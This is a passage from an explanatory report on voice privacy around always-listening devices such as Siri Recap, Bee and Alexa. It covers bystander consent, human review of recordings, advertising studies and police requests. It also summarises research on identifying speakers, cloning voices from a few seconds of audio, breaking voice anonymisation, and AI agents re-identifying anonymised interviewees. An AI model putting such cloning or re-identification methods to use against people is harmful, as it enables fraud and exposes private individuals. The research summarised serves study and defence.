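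Apple deletes the audio and doesn't train on the data, so it comes close to meeting two of the three demands that people make of listening devices. A right to have Apple delete voice data would therefore add very little for people near an Apple Watch. Their remaining complaint is that the watch captures their audio at all, which they can avoid only if they know it is listening.

### Apple's safeguards for other people

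Some of Apple's safeguards apply only to the wearer, which limits how well they protect bystanders. The wearer must opt in to the features and be at least 18. Apple describes no check on the age of people within earshot, so a parent's watch could presumably summarise what the children say at dinner.

Apple says the summaries omit content including financial data, government ID numbers, login details, hateful language and language that promotes self-harm, though it warns that the filter may miss things. It doesn't list health information, so the filter may not have failed when it allowed the summary of the therapy session, even though therapy is among the things most people would most want it to catch. But if it filtered out health information, wearers could lose notes of a doctor's instructions, which are among the things they might most want to keep.

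The lack of speaker labels gives bystanders some protection, especially in a crowd. It protects them much less in a two-person home, where the wearer can usually tell who said what. The summary can also include names if someone says them aloud. Siri Recap pauses when the wearer is listening to something through paired headphones or has noise cancellation on, but Bergmann notes that this does little for a colleague at the next desk.

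Live Rewind, which shows 15 seconds of speech for half a minute, plays a chime even when the watch is on silent, although Cox found that people in conversation sometimes couldn't hear it. Siri Recap can take notes all day but gives the people nearby no signal, though it notifies the wearer when it starts or stops on a schedule. Cost or battery life can't be the whole reason for the missing signal, since even a symbol on the watch face would give some warning.

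Without a signal, people have to rely on the wearer to tell them the device is listening. The CNN reporter usually asks for consent before using a device like Bee but found Siri Recap harder to describe, because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. *apple is listening who consented* (2026) considers six friends at a pub table, one of them wearing the watch. The other five never agreed to it and may not know whether it is on. Most people wouldn't ask someone to switch off their watch, because asking is awkward.

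House rules are hard to apply for the same reason. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman describes a gym whose signs forbid live streaming and ask members to keep other people out of their workout videos. Staff can enforce a rule about phones on tripods because they can see the phones, but they would have no way of telling which watches had Siri Recap on.

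Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Whittaker that Apple's approach largely protects its customers' data but does little for anyone else. Klosowski thinks technology companies increasingly treat privacy as a personal responsibility, but that it also depends on social contracts. Whittaker adds that Apple hasn't explained how other people can opt out when its customers use the features. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that people will behave differently if they worry that anyone might be "wearing a wire at all times".

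Raicu's prediction is plausible, but the trials don't test it. Most of the people the watches overheard didn't know it, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. The effect would depend on how many people own such devices and how many others know about them. Apple has shipped more than 280 million smartwatches, according to Cox, though only the newest can run the features.

Devices that listen all day would greatly help some wearers. Apple mentions people who are hard of hearing, and *apple is listening who consented* describes people who forget entire meetings because of poor working memory. A recap of their own conversations would give them most of what they need, so Apple could add a visible indicator without making the device much less useful to them. The indicator might draw attention to a disability they would rather keep private, which is a reason to make it the same for everybody.

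The reviewers who were less worried about privacy mostly complained that the summaries were too vague. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the safeguards limit the feature's usefulness. The CNN reporter also found many recaps uninformative, including one with the bullet point "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, goes further, suggesting that it may be impossible to build an assistant that knows more about its user and still preserves privacy (CNN article, as excerpted in EPIC's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks*).

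Schroeder's point only partly applies to bystanders. Much of the detail that would make a recap useful comes from the wearer's own meetings, and Apple could keep more of it while excluding conversations at the next table. In the reporters' tests, the feature was too vague about conversations the wearer cared about and too specific about other people's, so both seem to have some room for improvement.

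### Bee, pendants, glasses and OpenAI's speaker

Amazon's Bee, which Lung wore for comparison, costs about $50 and logs conversations in much more detail than Siri Recap does, according to Bergmann. Amazon, like Apple, says it deletes the audio, but a Bee owner keeps a transcript as well as a summary. A bystander would again have to ask the owner to delete the transcript. They would have more reason to ask, because it preserves their exact words, but it would also be more useful to them in a dispute over what they said.

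Meta's glasses are designed to wait for a wake phrase, so they should capture much less of the day than a Bee or Siri Recap, but the terms covering what they capture are looser. If the wearer has turned storage on, Meta may use recordings to improve its products, whereas Apple rules out training altogether. A recording of a bystander is therefore more likely to enter a company's training data through the glasses than through the watch, although the watch is more likely to be listening at any given moment.

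Smart glasses and recording accessories such as the Plaud NotePin S, a clip-on recorder, light up while they record. The CNN reporter notes that the lights can be hard to see, but still found Siri Recap less intrusive than Bee or the Plaud, both personally and for people nearby. That may be because the watch keeps less data, or because nothing on it reminded anyone that it was listening.

Several startups have made always-listening pendants. Whittaker is more concerned about companies like these than about Apple, and expects Apple's example to encourage them to build similar products with much weaker security. A bystander can't be expected to know each pendant's terms, or even which company made the one a stranger is wearing. OpenAI's home speaker is so far known from press reports, and OpenAI hasn't published terms for it, so nobody can say what it would retain or train on.

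### New Hampshire's review

Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*, reports that at least one US state, New Hampshire, is reviewing how its law applies to Apple's features. The privacy unit of the state's Department of Justice is conducting the review and has been in touch with Apple. The department's statement mentions technology that "may capture or retain audio" without people's knowledge. Apple has a strong reply about retention if its devices work as described, but a weaker one about capture.

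The department gave no further details because the review is continuing, and it hasn't accused Apple of breaking any law. The article's headline mentions multiple attorneys general, but the article confirms only New Hampshire's review. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's didn't respond. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, brought up the features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

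Many states require everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. Such laws usually cover eavesdropping too, according to *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, so Apple's claim that no recording exists may not satisfy them. The features are unavailable in the European Union for now, but Bergmann attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, rather than a privacy ruling.

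## Experiments on what a recorded voice reveals

Amazon deletes the audio of conversations recorded by Bee but keeps the transcripts. This protects people only to the extent that a voice reveals more than the words spoken.

### How software recognises a voice

A speaker-recognition model is a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, often between 192 and 512 of them. Engineers train it on thousands of speakers until clips of the same person produce similar lists, whatever the person is saying. The list is a voiceprint, though researchers usually call it an embedding. To compare two voiceprints $a$ and $b$, the software treats each as an arrow and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

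$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score near 1 means the arrows point almost the same way. If the score is above a threshold, the software labels both clips as coming from one person.

As with wake words, a higher threshold causes more misses and fewer false matches. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-match rate. Suppose five pairs of clips from the same speaker score 0.82, 0.75, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.38, and five pairs from different speakers score 0.52, 0.31, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.04. With the threshold at 0.45, the software misses one of the five same-speaker pairs (0.38) and accepts one of the five different-speaker pairs (0.52), so the EER is 20%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

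*Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports results on VoxCeleb1, a standard test made from YouTube clips of celebrities. An older statistical method had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.8%, and a later neural network, ECAPA-TDNN, had one of 0.8%. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) reached 0.35% using only four seconds of each clip.

Speakers are harder to recognize in a noisy room such as a kitchen. When Borodin and colleagues degraded the clips in 26 ways, including noise, echo and compression, the EER rose to 1.99%. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one version of ECAPA-TDNN on several collections. Its EER was 0.91% on VoxCeleb1, 6.5% on VOiCES, which contains speech recorded by distant microphones in rooms, and 18.3% on CN-Celeb, a varied collection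 of Chinese speech. VOiCES is probably the closest of these to what a smart speaker records, but it wasn't recorded in people's homes.

An EER of 6.5% would be too high to find one guest among a million customers, since the search would return about 65,000 false matches. It would usually be low enough to tell which of four people in a household was speaking. Large searches look more practical with clean audio. When Borodin and colleagues searched VoxCeleb1 for the clip most similar to a given one, the match came from the same speaker more than 99.9% of the time, although some matches may have come from the same video as the original. This supports the EDPB's doubts about de-linked recordings, at least when the audio is clear.

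### The same words in another voice

Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, separated the voice from the words. They transcribed people's speech automatically and had synthetic voices read the transcripts aloud, which removed the speaker's pitch, tone and timing. They then trained a recogniser to identify the original speakers anyway. These are its error rates:

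| Kind of speech | Original audio | Same words, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook readings | 0.4% | 34.8% |
| Conversations | 6.5% | 45.9% |

The audiobook readers were easier to identify from words alone because most had read different books. The easiest to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, published in 1899. Conversation is closer to what a household device picks up, and in conversation the words alone identified speakers little better than guessing. When the team added conversations to the recogniser's training data, the EERs for conversation fell to 3.0% with the original audio and 43.3% with the words alone. A company that trained on its own customers' recordings might see a similar improvement.

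The conversational clips lasted 2 to 30 seconds, so the result applies to a single request or false wake, not to months of transcripts.

### Age, accent, emotion and illness

Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained classifiers on the voices of nearly 6,000 celebrities and tested them on 118 others. The guesses in this table are random but weighted by how common each category is:

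| Trait | Categories | Guessing | From one clip | From many clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age | 3 | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent | 29 | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession | 6 | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Sex is easy to infer from a voice and accent fairly easy, but a single clip does little to improve a guess about age. The accent labels were actually the speakers' nationalities. The result for profession may partly reflect where people were speaking, since an athlete's interviews sound different from an actor's for reasons unrelated to the voice.

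The team had all four labels for 72 speakers, and 31.9% of them had a combination of inferred traits that no other speaker shared. However, the categories allow only 1,044 combinations, so among a million customers the average profile would fit almost a thousand people. Inferred traits are more useful for narrowing a search or targeting adverts than for identifying someone.

General-purpose AI models can make some of the same inferences without special training. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine open models averaged 92.9% accuracy in identifying a speaker's sex, but only 30.5% for age and 25.9% for accent. When the models received a transcript instead of the audio, even the best results fell below random guessing.

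No model reached 50% on health. This is poor evidence that voice recordings reveal illness, because the labels came from public records rather than medical examinations at the time of recording. It is also poor evidence that they don't, because some models refused to answer and a specialised medical classifier might do better.

The evidence for claims about emotion is also weak. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier recognised 71% of emotions on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The speech came from ten actors, and the classifier had to label it neutral, sad, angry or happy. Each test used two actors whose speech wasn't in the training data. People who ask a device to set a timer aren't acting out an emotion, and many of their moods don't fit the four labels.

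None of these trait experiments used recordings from homes, where noise and distance from the microphone would presumably lower the accuracy. But a company may hold hundreds of clips of each customer, and Rahman and colleagues' results improved with more clips.

### Cloning a voice from stored recordings

Current systems need very little audio to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), a clone's similarity to the speaker rose as the sample lengthened from about one second to four, then levelled off. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), people's average similarity rating rose only from 3.87 with a two-second sample to 4.03 with eight seconds. On most of the smart speakers that Dubois and colleagues tested, the median false wake lasted up to four seconds, so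 an ordinary request or a single false wake could supply enough speech for a rough clone.

More audio still helps some systems. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish text-to-speech system, recommends 20 to 30 seconds and reports that the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a better clone than the first 20. In the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), using three clips instead of one raised a similarity score from 0.605 to 0.633.

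Given these findings, a large store of recordings is more dangerous than a single clip. The figures in the Garner case imply about 240 recordings a month, from which a thief could pick the few made when the owner was close to the device and the television was off. Most of these experiments used clear speech, and recordings from across a noisy room would probably produce worse clones.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. They accepted a clone as the real person about 80% of the time, but rarely confused two different people whose voices were similar. Like someone answering a fraudulent call, these listeners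 had not been told that some voices might be artificial. Another 300 people, who knew to look for fakes, identified 60.8% of the clones as fake.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people of whether speech was real or fake, covering 138 speech systems. Participants spotted 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems. They recognised real speech as real 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Better cloning may therefore harm even people whose voices nobody has copied, by making others less willing to believe genuine recordings of them. Detection software was right 94.5% of the time, but few people use it during phone calls.

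Listening tests don't closely resemble fraud. Most use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, whereas a fraudulent caller can invent an emergency and hurry the victim. But *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners didn't know the speakers, and that a partner or close friend might be harder to fool. No one yet knows how often a clone made from kitchen recordings would deceive the speaker's own family.

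A voice, unlike a password, can't be replaced after a breach. But a thief has little reason to break into Amazon for the voice of someone who has already posted hours of video. A breach would add the most risk for people with no public recordings, including many children and guests. It could also expose the names, routines and family relationships that make a fraudulent call believable.

### Disguising the voice

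Voice anonymisation would let a company keep audio for some purposes with less risk. It makes a recording sound like a different speaker while preserving the words and sometimes the emotion. Researchers compare methods in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, where a higher equal error rate (EER) for the attacker means better protection.

In the 2024 challenge, the attacker's EER was 4.6% on untouched speech. The best protection came from a system that transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read the transcript, which raised the EER to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing. It also removed nearly all the emotion, and the emotion classifier's score fell from 71% to 30.6%. Among the systems that followed the rules and reached an EER of 40%, the best at preserving emotion scored 47%. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that no single system was best at all three tasks of hiding identity, keeping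 the words and keeping the emotion.

Those figures depend on the attacker. The organisers' standard attacker had a copy of the anonymisation software and trained its recogniser on disguised speech, but it used a fixed design. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited other teams to build stronger attacks on seven of the systems. The best attacks cut the EER by 25% to 44%. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, though the strongest systems still kept the EER above 25%.

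Some of that weakness may come from the test. The challenge uses audiobook readings, and Franzreb and colleagues showed that speakers in these readings can be identified by their vocabulary. One attack in the 2025 contest trained only on text. A household recording wouldn't usually contain such distinctive words, but it might contain several voices, a television or a child, and the challenge tests none of these.

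Hiding a speaker's identity doesn't necessarily hide traits such as sex and accent. *VoxGuard* (2025) found that simple attacks could still expose both after anonymisation. Rahman and colleagues tested four methods of disguising voices. A classifier trained only on undisguised voices still identified the speaker's sex 80% of the time with one method, and between 47% and 67% of the time with the others.

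A company that used anonymisation would also have to delete the original recordings. As with de-linking, it might then be unable to find a person's clips when they asked for deletion. Effective anonymisation would make deletion less urgent, but with an equal error rate (EER) of 25%, people would still have reason to ask for it.

### When only the transcript remains

Deleting the audio and any copies prevents anyone from stealing the recording to clone the voice, matching the recording to another one, or inferring sex, accent or mood from the sound. The company also has to delete the voiceprint, which Illinois protects under its biometric law, because it is enough to recognise the person in later recordings. Some speech systems can generate a voice directly from an embedding, so a stolen voiceprint might also help with cloning. Speech that has already influenced a trained model is a separate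 problem.

A long transcript can still identify someone by their way of talking. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,944 pairs of telephone conversations in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*. Pairs from the same person covered different topics and pairs from different people covered the same topic, so the software couldn't identify speakers by subject matter. It became more accurate with more utterances, even when the voice was completely disguised. Errors in automatic transcripts don't prevent this. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) suggest in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* that the errors may even help, because a system's mistakes can reflect how a person speaks.

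Paraphrasing the transcripts reduced the attack's performance to roughly chance. A short summary like Siri Recap's probably hides a person's style for the same reason, but it can still contain facts that identify them.

AI agents can now search the web for those facts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, removed the direct identifiers and asked AI models to name the speakers. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of them. These rates probably overstate the risk to most households, because all the subjects had described themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about their lives. When the researchers tried 1,250 real anonymised interviews, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because they had no list of the speakers' real identities to check against.

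Often nobody needs to identify the speaker, because the transcript is already in a named customer's account. The words can also reveal things that the voice doesn't. Someone who mentions their diabetes at dinner discloses it far more reliably than any model in Wang and colleagues' test could infer it, and the disclosure stays in the transcript after the audio is gone.

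## What observers found companies doing with recordings

A company that overheard at dinner that somebody had diabetes could use the information to sell advertising. Many people believe that phones and speakers listen for such remarks. Outsiders can't see what happens on Amazon's or Google's servers, so researchers have given assistants known commands and checked what the companies and their advertisers then seem to know.

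### Nine invented Echo owners

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented owner interested in one subject, such as fashion, pets or religion. On each speaker, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Amazon's name for apps) for that subject and had a synthetic voice speak the skills' sample commands. A tenth account, the control, used no skills. They then visited 200 websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an advert, since advertisers usually bid more when they know something about a person.

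Installing the skills made no noticeable difference to the bids, but using them did. After use, the median bids for the nine accounts were about two to five times the control's. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found significantly higher bids for six of the nine. The study's most quoted figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bids for the health account with the control's average. That account was one of the three whose bids weren't significantly higher overall.

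The team also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. Amazon had listed fashion as an interest for the fashion account, and home and kitchen products for the smart-home account. It later added pet supplies to the smart-home account, for no obvious reason, and it returned no interests for six of the nine accounts. A few adverts also matched the accounts' skills. For example, a dehumidifier advert appeared seven times, only for the health account, which had a skill that reported air quality.

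The bids are weaker evidence than they look because each subject had only one account, so anything odd about an account could have affected all its bids. The control used no skills, so higher bids could also reflect an active customer rather than a particular interest. Amazon's own list of interests is harder to explain in either of these ways.

The researchers ran the speakers' traffic through their own router to see where the data went. Of 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted outside companies, including some in advertising. In the browser, 41 advertising companies matched their cookies with Amazon's, a process that lets two companies recognise the same browser. These companies outbid other advertisers on most accounts, possibly because Amazon had shared information about Alexa use. But their average bid was also about three times as high as other advertisers' on the control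 account, for which Amazon had no skill use to share.

Amazon's spokesperson called many of Iqbal and colleagues' conclusions "inaccurate inferences or speculation", according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon and third parties use Alexa voice data for ads*, and said that the company doesn't share Alexa requests with advertising networks. The spokesperson also confirmed the central finding, saying that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform adverts on Amazon and elsewhere. Iqbal and colleagues hadn't found this use in Amazon's policies, and Amazon added it to its Alexa pages after they released the study.

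The study can't show what Amazon does with raw audio. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see where it went but not what it contained, and they spoke only commands meant for Alexa. A record of those commands is enough to explain every advert they saw. 9to5Mac reported both that companies used the audio to target adverts and that the study had found them sharing only transcripts, but the study couldn't have established either. Search Engine Land quotes Amazon's argument in a later lawsuit that it uses "certain transaction data" from Alexa for advertising, and that the plaintiffs had no basis for saying it uses recordings.

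### Shopping commands and ordinary questions

In a larger test, reported in *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) used ten accounts for each invented owner. They put 24,530 queries to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri over 20 months, then checked which labels the companies had attached to each account.

In tests of Alexa, researchers compared factual questions about a subject with commands such as adding a product to a shopping list. Amazon assigned the expected interest to every account used for commands, after about eight days on average, but to none used for questions. This suggests that Amazon builds its advertising profiles from what people do through Alexa, and that just talking to it about a subject adds little.

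Google assigned demographic labels, often before it had any evidence for them. Of 200 new, unused accounts, 195 already had the labels "homeowners" and "not parents". After the researchers asked questions that a tenant might ask, Google changed the label to "renters" on 80% of the accounts in that group. It never identified the owners as parents on accounts whose questions suggested that they had children. Typed searches changed Google's labels in about two days on average, compared with 18 for spoken questions, so people concerned about Google's profile of them have more reason to worry about typed searches.

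Apple's data files contained no such labels for Siri users. This is decent evidence that Apple doesn't profile people from their Siri requests, if Apple disclosed everything it holds.

### Whether devices eavesdrop to target adverts

Neither team ran the most direct test, which is to discuss one product near a device without saying the wake word, discuss a different product near a second device, and see whether the adverts differ. The case against eavesdropping is therefore indirect, but it is fairly strong for smart speakers. If Amazon assigns no advertising interest to someone who asks Alexa 30 questions about pet products, it has little reason to secretly analyse that person's conversations about their dog. Constant streaming would also probably have shown up in the network traffic that Dubois and colleagues monitored in 2020. The evidence is weaker for phones, because these tests covered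 only the assistants and a phone can run many companies' apps.

The best-known evidence that devices eavesdrop came from the advertising industry. Cox Media Group, an American media company, tried to sell advertisers a service called "Active Listening". According to Willison (2026), the company claimed in its sales presentation that smart devices capture people's intentions by listening to their conversations. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC, alleged in May 2026 that the service used no voice data, and that Cox Media Group and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three firms settled for $930,000, and the FTC made its orders final in August, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026). Because the firms settled, no court tested the allegations. If the allegations are true, the presentation is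 evidence of false advertising rather than eavesdropping.

Assistants can still seem to be eavesdropping. WashU, the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, gives the example of someone who asks a speaker for a Rolling Stones song and later sees an advert for a Rolling Stones poster on Instagram. The request may well have led to the advert, but the person made that request on purpose.

Deleting a recording wouldn't necessarily stop targeted adverts. The Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Studio* points out that if someone buys a pregnancy test through Alexa and deletes the recording, Amazon still has a record of the purchase and may use it for advertising. Amazon confirms that it may keep records of what Alexa did, including the products a customer searched for. People who mainly object to advertising would therefore benefit more from turning off targeted adverts than from deleting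 audio.

### The people who listened in 2019

The companies sent recordings to human listeners, and few customers knew it until 2019. Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (2019) relied on workers who had signed nondisclosure agreements. Two of them described nine-hour shifts with as many as 1,000 clips, or about one every half minute. Reviewers occasionally heard things like a child screaming for help. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* reports that thousands of employees and contractors did this work, in offices from Boston to Romania and India.

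Amazon replied that reviewers heard only a small sample of recordings and that it had zero tolerance for abuse, according to 6abc's *Thousands of Amazon employees listening to Alexa questions, report says* (2019). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some reviewers could also look up customers' home addresses. *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Price, 2019) explains that these reviewers had customers' coordinates and could type them into mapping software.

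In July 2019, reporters at the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS gathered testimony and listened to more than 1,000 clips from Google's assistant, with the help of a subcontractor's employee, for *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. In 153 of the clips, nobody had given the "OK Google" command. These included arguments, bedroom conversations and professional phone calls.

Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but the reporters could still find some of the people who had said their addresses aloud. One couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers also had to look up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly, and often worked out who was speaking. These identifications, made without voice recognition software, support the EDPB's view that removing an account name doesn't make a recording anonymous.

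The 153 clips are up to 15% of VRT's collection, compared with about 1% of recordings in the Garner evidence. But VRT's clips weren't a random sample, because Google sent human reviewers speech that its software had trouble with, which probably included more false wakes than usual.

Google told VRT that its reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings. At that rate, reviewers would hear about six recordings a year from a speaker that made 240 a month, the average implied by the Garner figures for Alexa. On these numbers, most regular users would have had at least one recording heard. Google defended the practice as necessary and said it would investigate the leak, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*.

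Later that month, an anonymous contractor told The Guardian that people who checked Siri's responses regularly heard medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. Most of the sensitive material came from accidental activations, especially on the Apple Watch, which could record for 30 seconds. The sound of a zip was often enough to start Siri. The contractor said that location, contact details and app data accompanied the recordings, while Apple said it didn't associate requests with a user's Apple ID. Both statements can be true, but removing the Apple ID gives limited protection if the recordings come with those other details.

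Another former Siri contractor gave a calmer account. According to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*, reviewers got through more than 1,000 clips a shift, mostly ordinary commands a few seconds long. Both accounts can be true, because if 1% of 1,000 clips were accidental, a reviewer would hear ten every shift even though customers rarely triggered them.

Reviewers had little guidance on what to do about disturbing recordings. The Guardian's source could report an accidental activation only as a technical problem. One of VRT's sources had to transcribe a recording of a woman who was clearly in distress, and knew of no clear guidelines for such cases.

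### What the companies changed

Harding (2019) reported in early August that Apple and Google had both suspended human review. At the end of that month, Apple apologised in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) and announced that it would stop keeping audio by default, though it would still use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. Only Apple employees would listen to audio that people opted in to sharing, and they would try to delete accidental recordings. Apple also said that reviewers had heard less than 0.2% of Siri audio, after earlier telling The Guardian that the share was less than 1%.

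Amazon kept human review on by default but lets customers choose not to save recordings, so Alexa users have to know that the option exists. Apple made review opt-in, which benefits Siri users even if they never open the settings. The opt-in setting had a bug in iOS 15, which Apple fixed in iOS 15.4, according to 9to5Mac.

### The French investigation of Siri

Thomas Le Bonniec transcribed Siri recordings in English and French for an Apple contractor in Ireland until he quit in protest in the summer of 2019. Tsai's *French Siri Spying Lawsuit* quotes a news report in which he says the job involved listening to thousands of recordings, which could reveal intimate moments and identify the people speaking. He later wrote to data protection authorities across Europe to complain that they weren't enforcing the law, according to Biometric Update's *Former Apple contractor blows whistle again over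 non-enforcement of privacy violation allegations*.

The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) filed a criminal complaint against Apple in Paris on 13 February 2025, according to its *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l'assistant vocal d'Apple* (2025). Latombe, a French member of parliament, lists violation of privacy and unlawful data processing among the complaint's grounds in *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*.

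Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Apple's Siri following complaint* (2025) reports that French prosecutors confirmed on 6 October 2025 that they were investigating Siri and had passed the case to cybercrime police. That appears to be the latest public step, and it isn't a finding against Apple. According to SC Media, Apple told reporters that it has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reports that a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post from January 2025 and declined to comment further.

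Apple's denial is about advertisers, while Le Bonniec's complaint is about the people who listened to recordings. Le Bonniec wants the investigation to establish how many recordings Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them. No reviewer could know this, but police may be able to find out. Le Bonniec's evidence ends in 2019, before Apple's changes took effect, so it can't show how Apple treats recordings now.

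### The Echo setting that Amazon removed

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" that made the speaker process their requests itself. SBS's *How much information are the smart speakers in your home absorbing?* reports that Amazon offered it only in the United States. According to WashU, it worked on three Echo models, and Amazon said that very few customers, all of them using English, had chosen it.

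Amazon told SBS that it removed the setting to concentrate on the privacy controls customers use most, and because its generative AI features need the processing power of its cloud. The setting's low take-up proves little, because most Echo owners couldn't have used it. The second reason is better, because a small speaker can't run a large language model, as Umar Iqbal, who led the advertising study, acknowledged to WashU. But Iqbal added that Apple is more selective about what it sends to the cloud, so modern AI doesn't have to rule out local processing.

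Amazon customers can still choose not to save recordings, but this disables Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking. Even then, Amazon keeps the transcripts for 30 days unless the customer deletes them sooner.

Before March 2025, people who used the old setting could choose not to send recordings to Amazon. They no longer have that option and must rely on Amazon to delete the recordings. If Amazon does so promptly, the risk of human review or a later data breach has changed little.

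### Current defaults

The table compares what the three companies say about their assistants. Amazon's and Google's terms are from 2026. Google's cover its Gemini apps, so the terms for a speaker that still runs the older Google Assistant may differ. Apple's rules are the ones it announced in 2019. Apple's opt-in setting still existed in September 2026, when Hively (2026), in *You Should Probably Have The "Improve Siri & Dictation" Setting Off*, advised people not to use it.

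| | Amazon Alexa | Google Gemini | Apple Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by default | Audio and transcripts | Chats, with audio depending on settings | Transcripts, no audio |
| For how long | Until the user deletes them or sets a limit of 3 or 18 months | Up to three years after human review; 72 hours for temporary chats | Unlinked from the device's random identifier after six months |
| Human review | An "extremely small" sample | Some chats, which Google first disconnects from the account | Audio only if the user opts in |
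| Training | Yes, with a control for voice recordings | Depends on settings; never temporary chats | Transcripts by default, audio if the user opts in |
| What survives deletion | Records of purchases and other actions, copies attached to feedback, trained models | Chats that people have reviewed | The 2019 rules promise deletion only of accidental recordings |

Apple's default settings protect audio of a customer's voice best, but all three companies can keep some of the customer's words as text. Alexa customers who want similar protection have to find the option not to save recordings. If a customer says "Alexa, I have feedback" or marks an answer as bad, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript even after the customer deletes the original, so complaining about a false wake can preserve a record of it.

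### Police requests

Police can also obtain stored recordings. Kathryn Gledhill-Tucker of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told SBS that a recording device in every home is "appealing to law enforcement". In the known cases, police requested recordings that a company already held, rather than listening live.

The best-known case is State of Arkansas v. Bates. In November 2015, Victor Collins died in a hot tub at James Bates's house, and police later obtained a warrant for recordings from Bates's Echo. Amazon provided some account information but resisted handing over recordings, arguing that the First Amendment protects what people ask Alexa. Amazon gave prosecutors the recordings in March 2017, after Bates agreed. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge later that year. In 2018, a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over two days of recordings from an Echo in a house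 where two women had been killed.

A speaker that works as designed records little of use in such cases, because few people say the wake word during an attack. Police are relying on a false wake, or on a request that happened to capture something in the background. The more false wakes a company stores, the more likely police are to find a useful one. Under Amazon's current terms, if a customer chose not to save recordings, police with a warrant could normally obtain only 30 days of transcripts. This limited storage protects people from unjustified searches, but it could also deprive a suspect or a victim's family of the only recording of what happened.

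## Studies of what users know, want and do

Companies let customers delete recordings or choose not to save them, but few customers seem to do either. Perhaps they don't mind a company keeping what they say to a speaker, or they are unaware of the controls or find them hard to use. When Amazon removed the setting that kept recordings off its servers, it said it was concentrating on the controls customers use most. Low use is a good reason to drop a control only if most customers don't mind the company keeping their recordings.

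### Owners in 2017 and 2019

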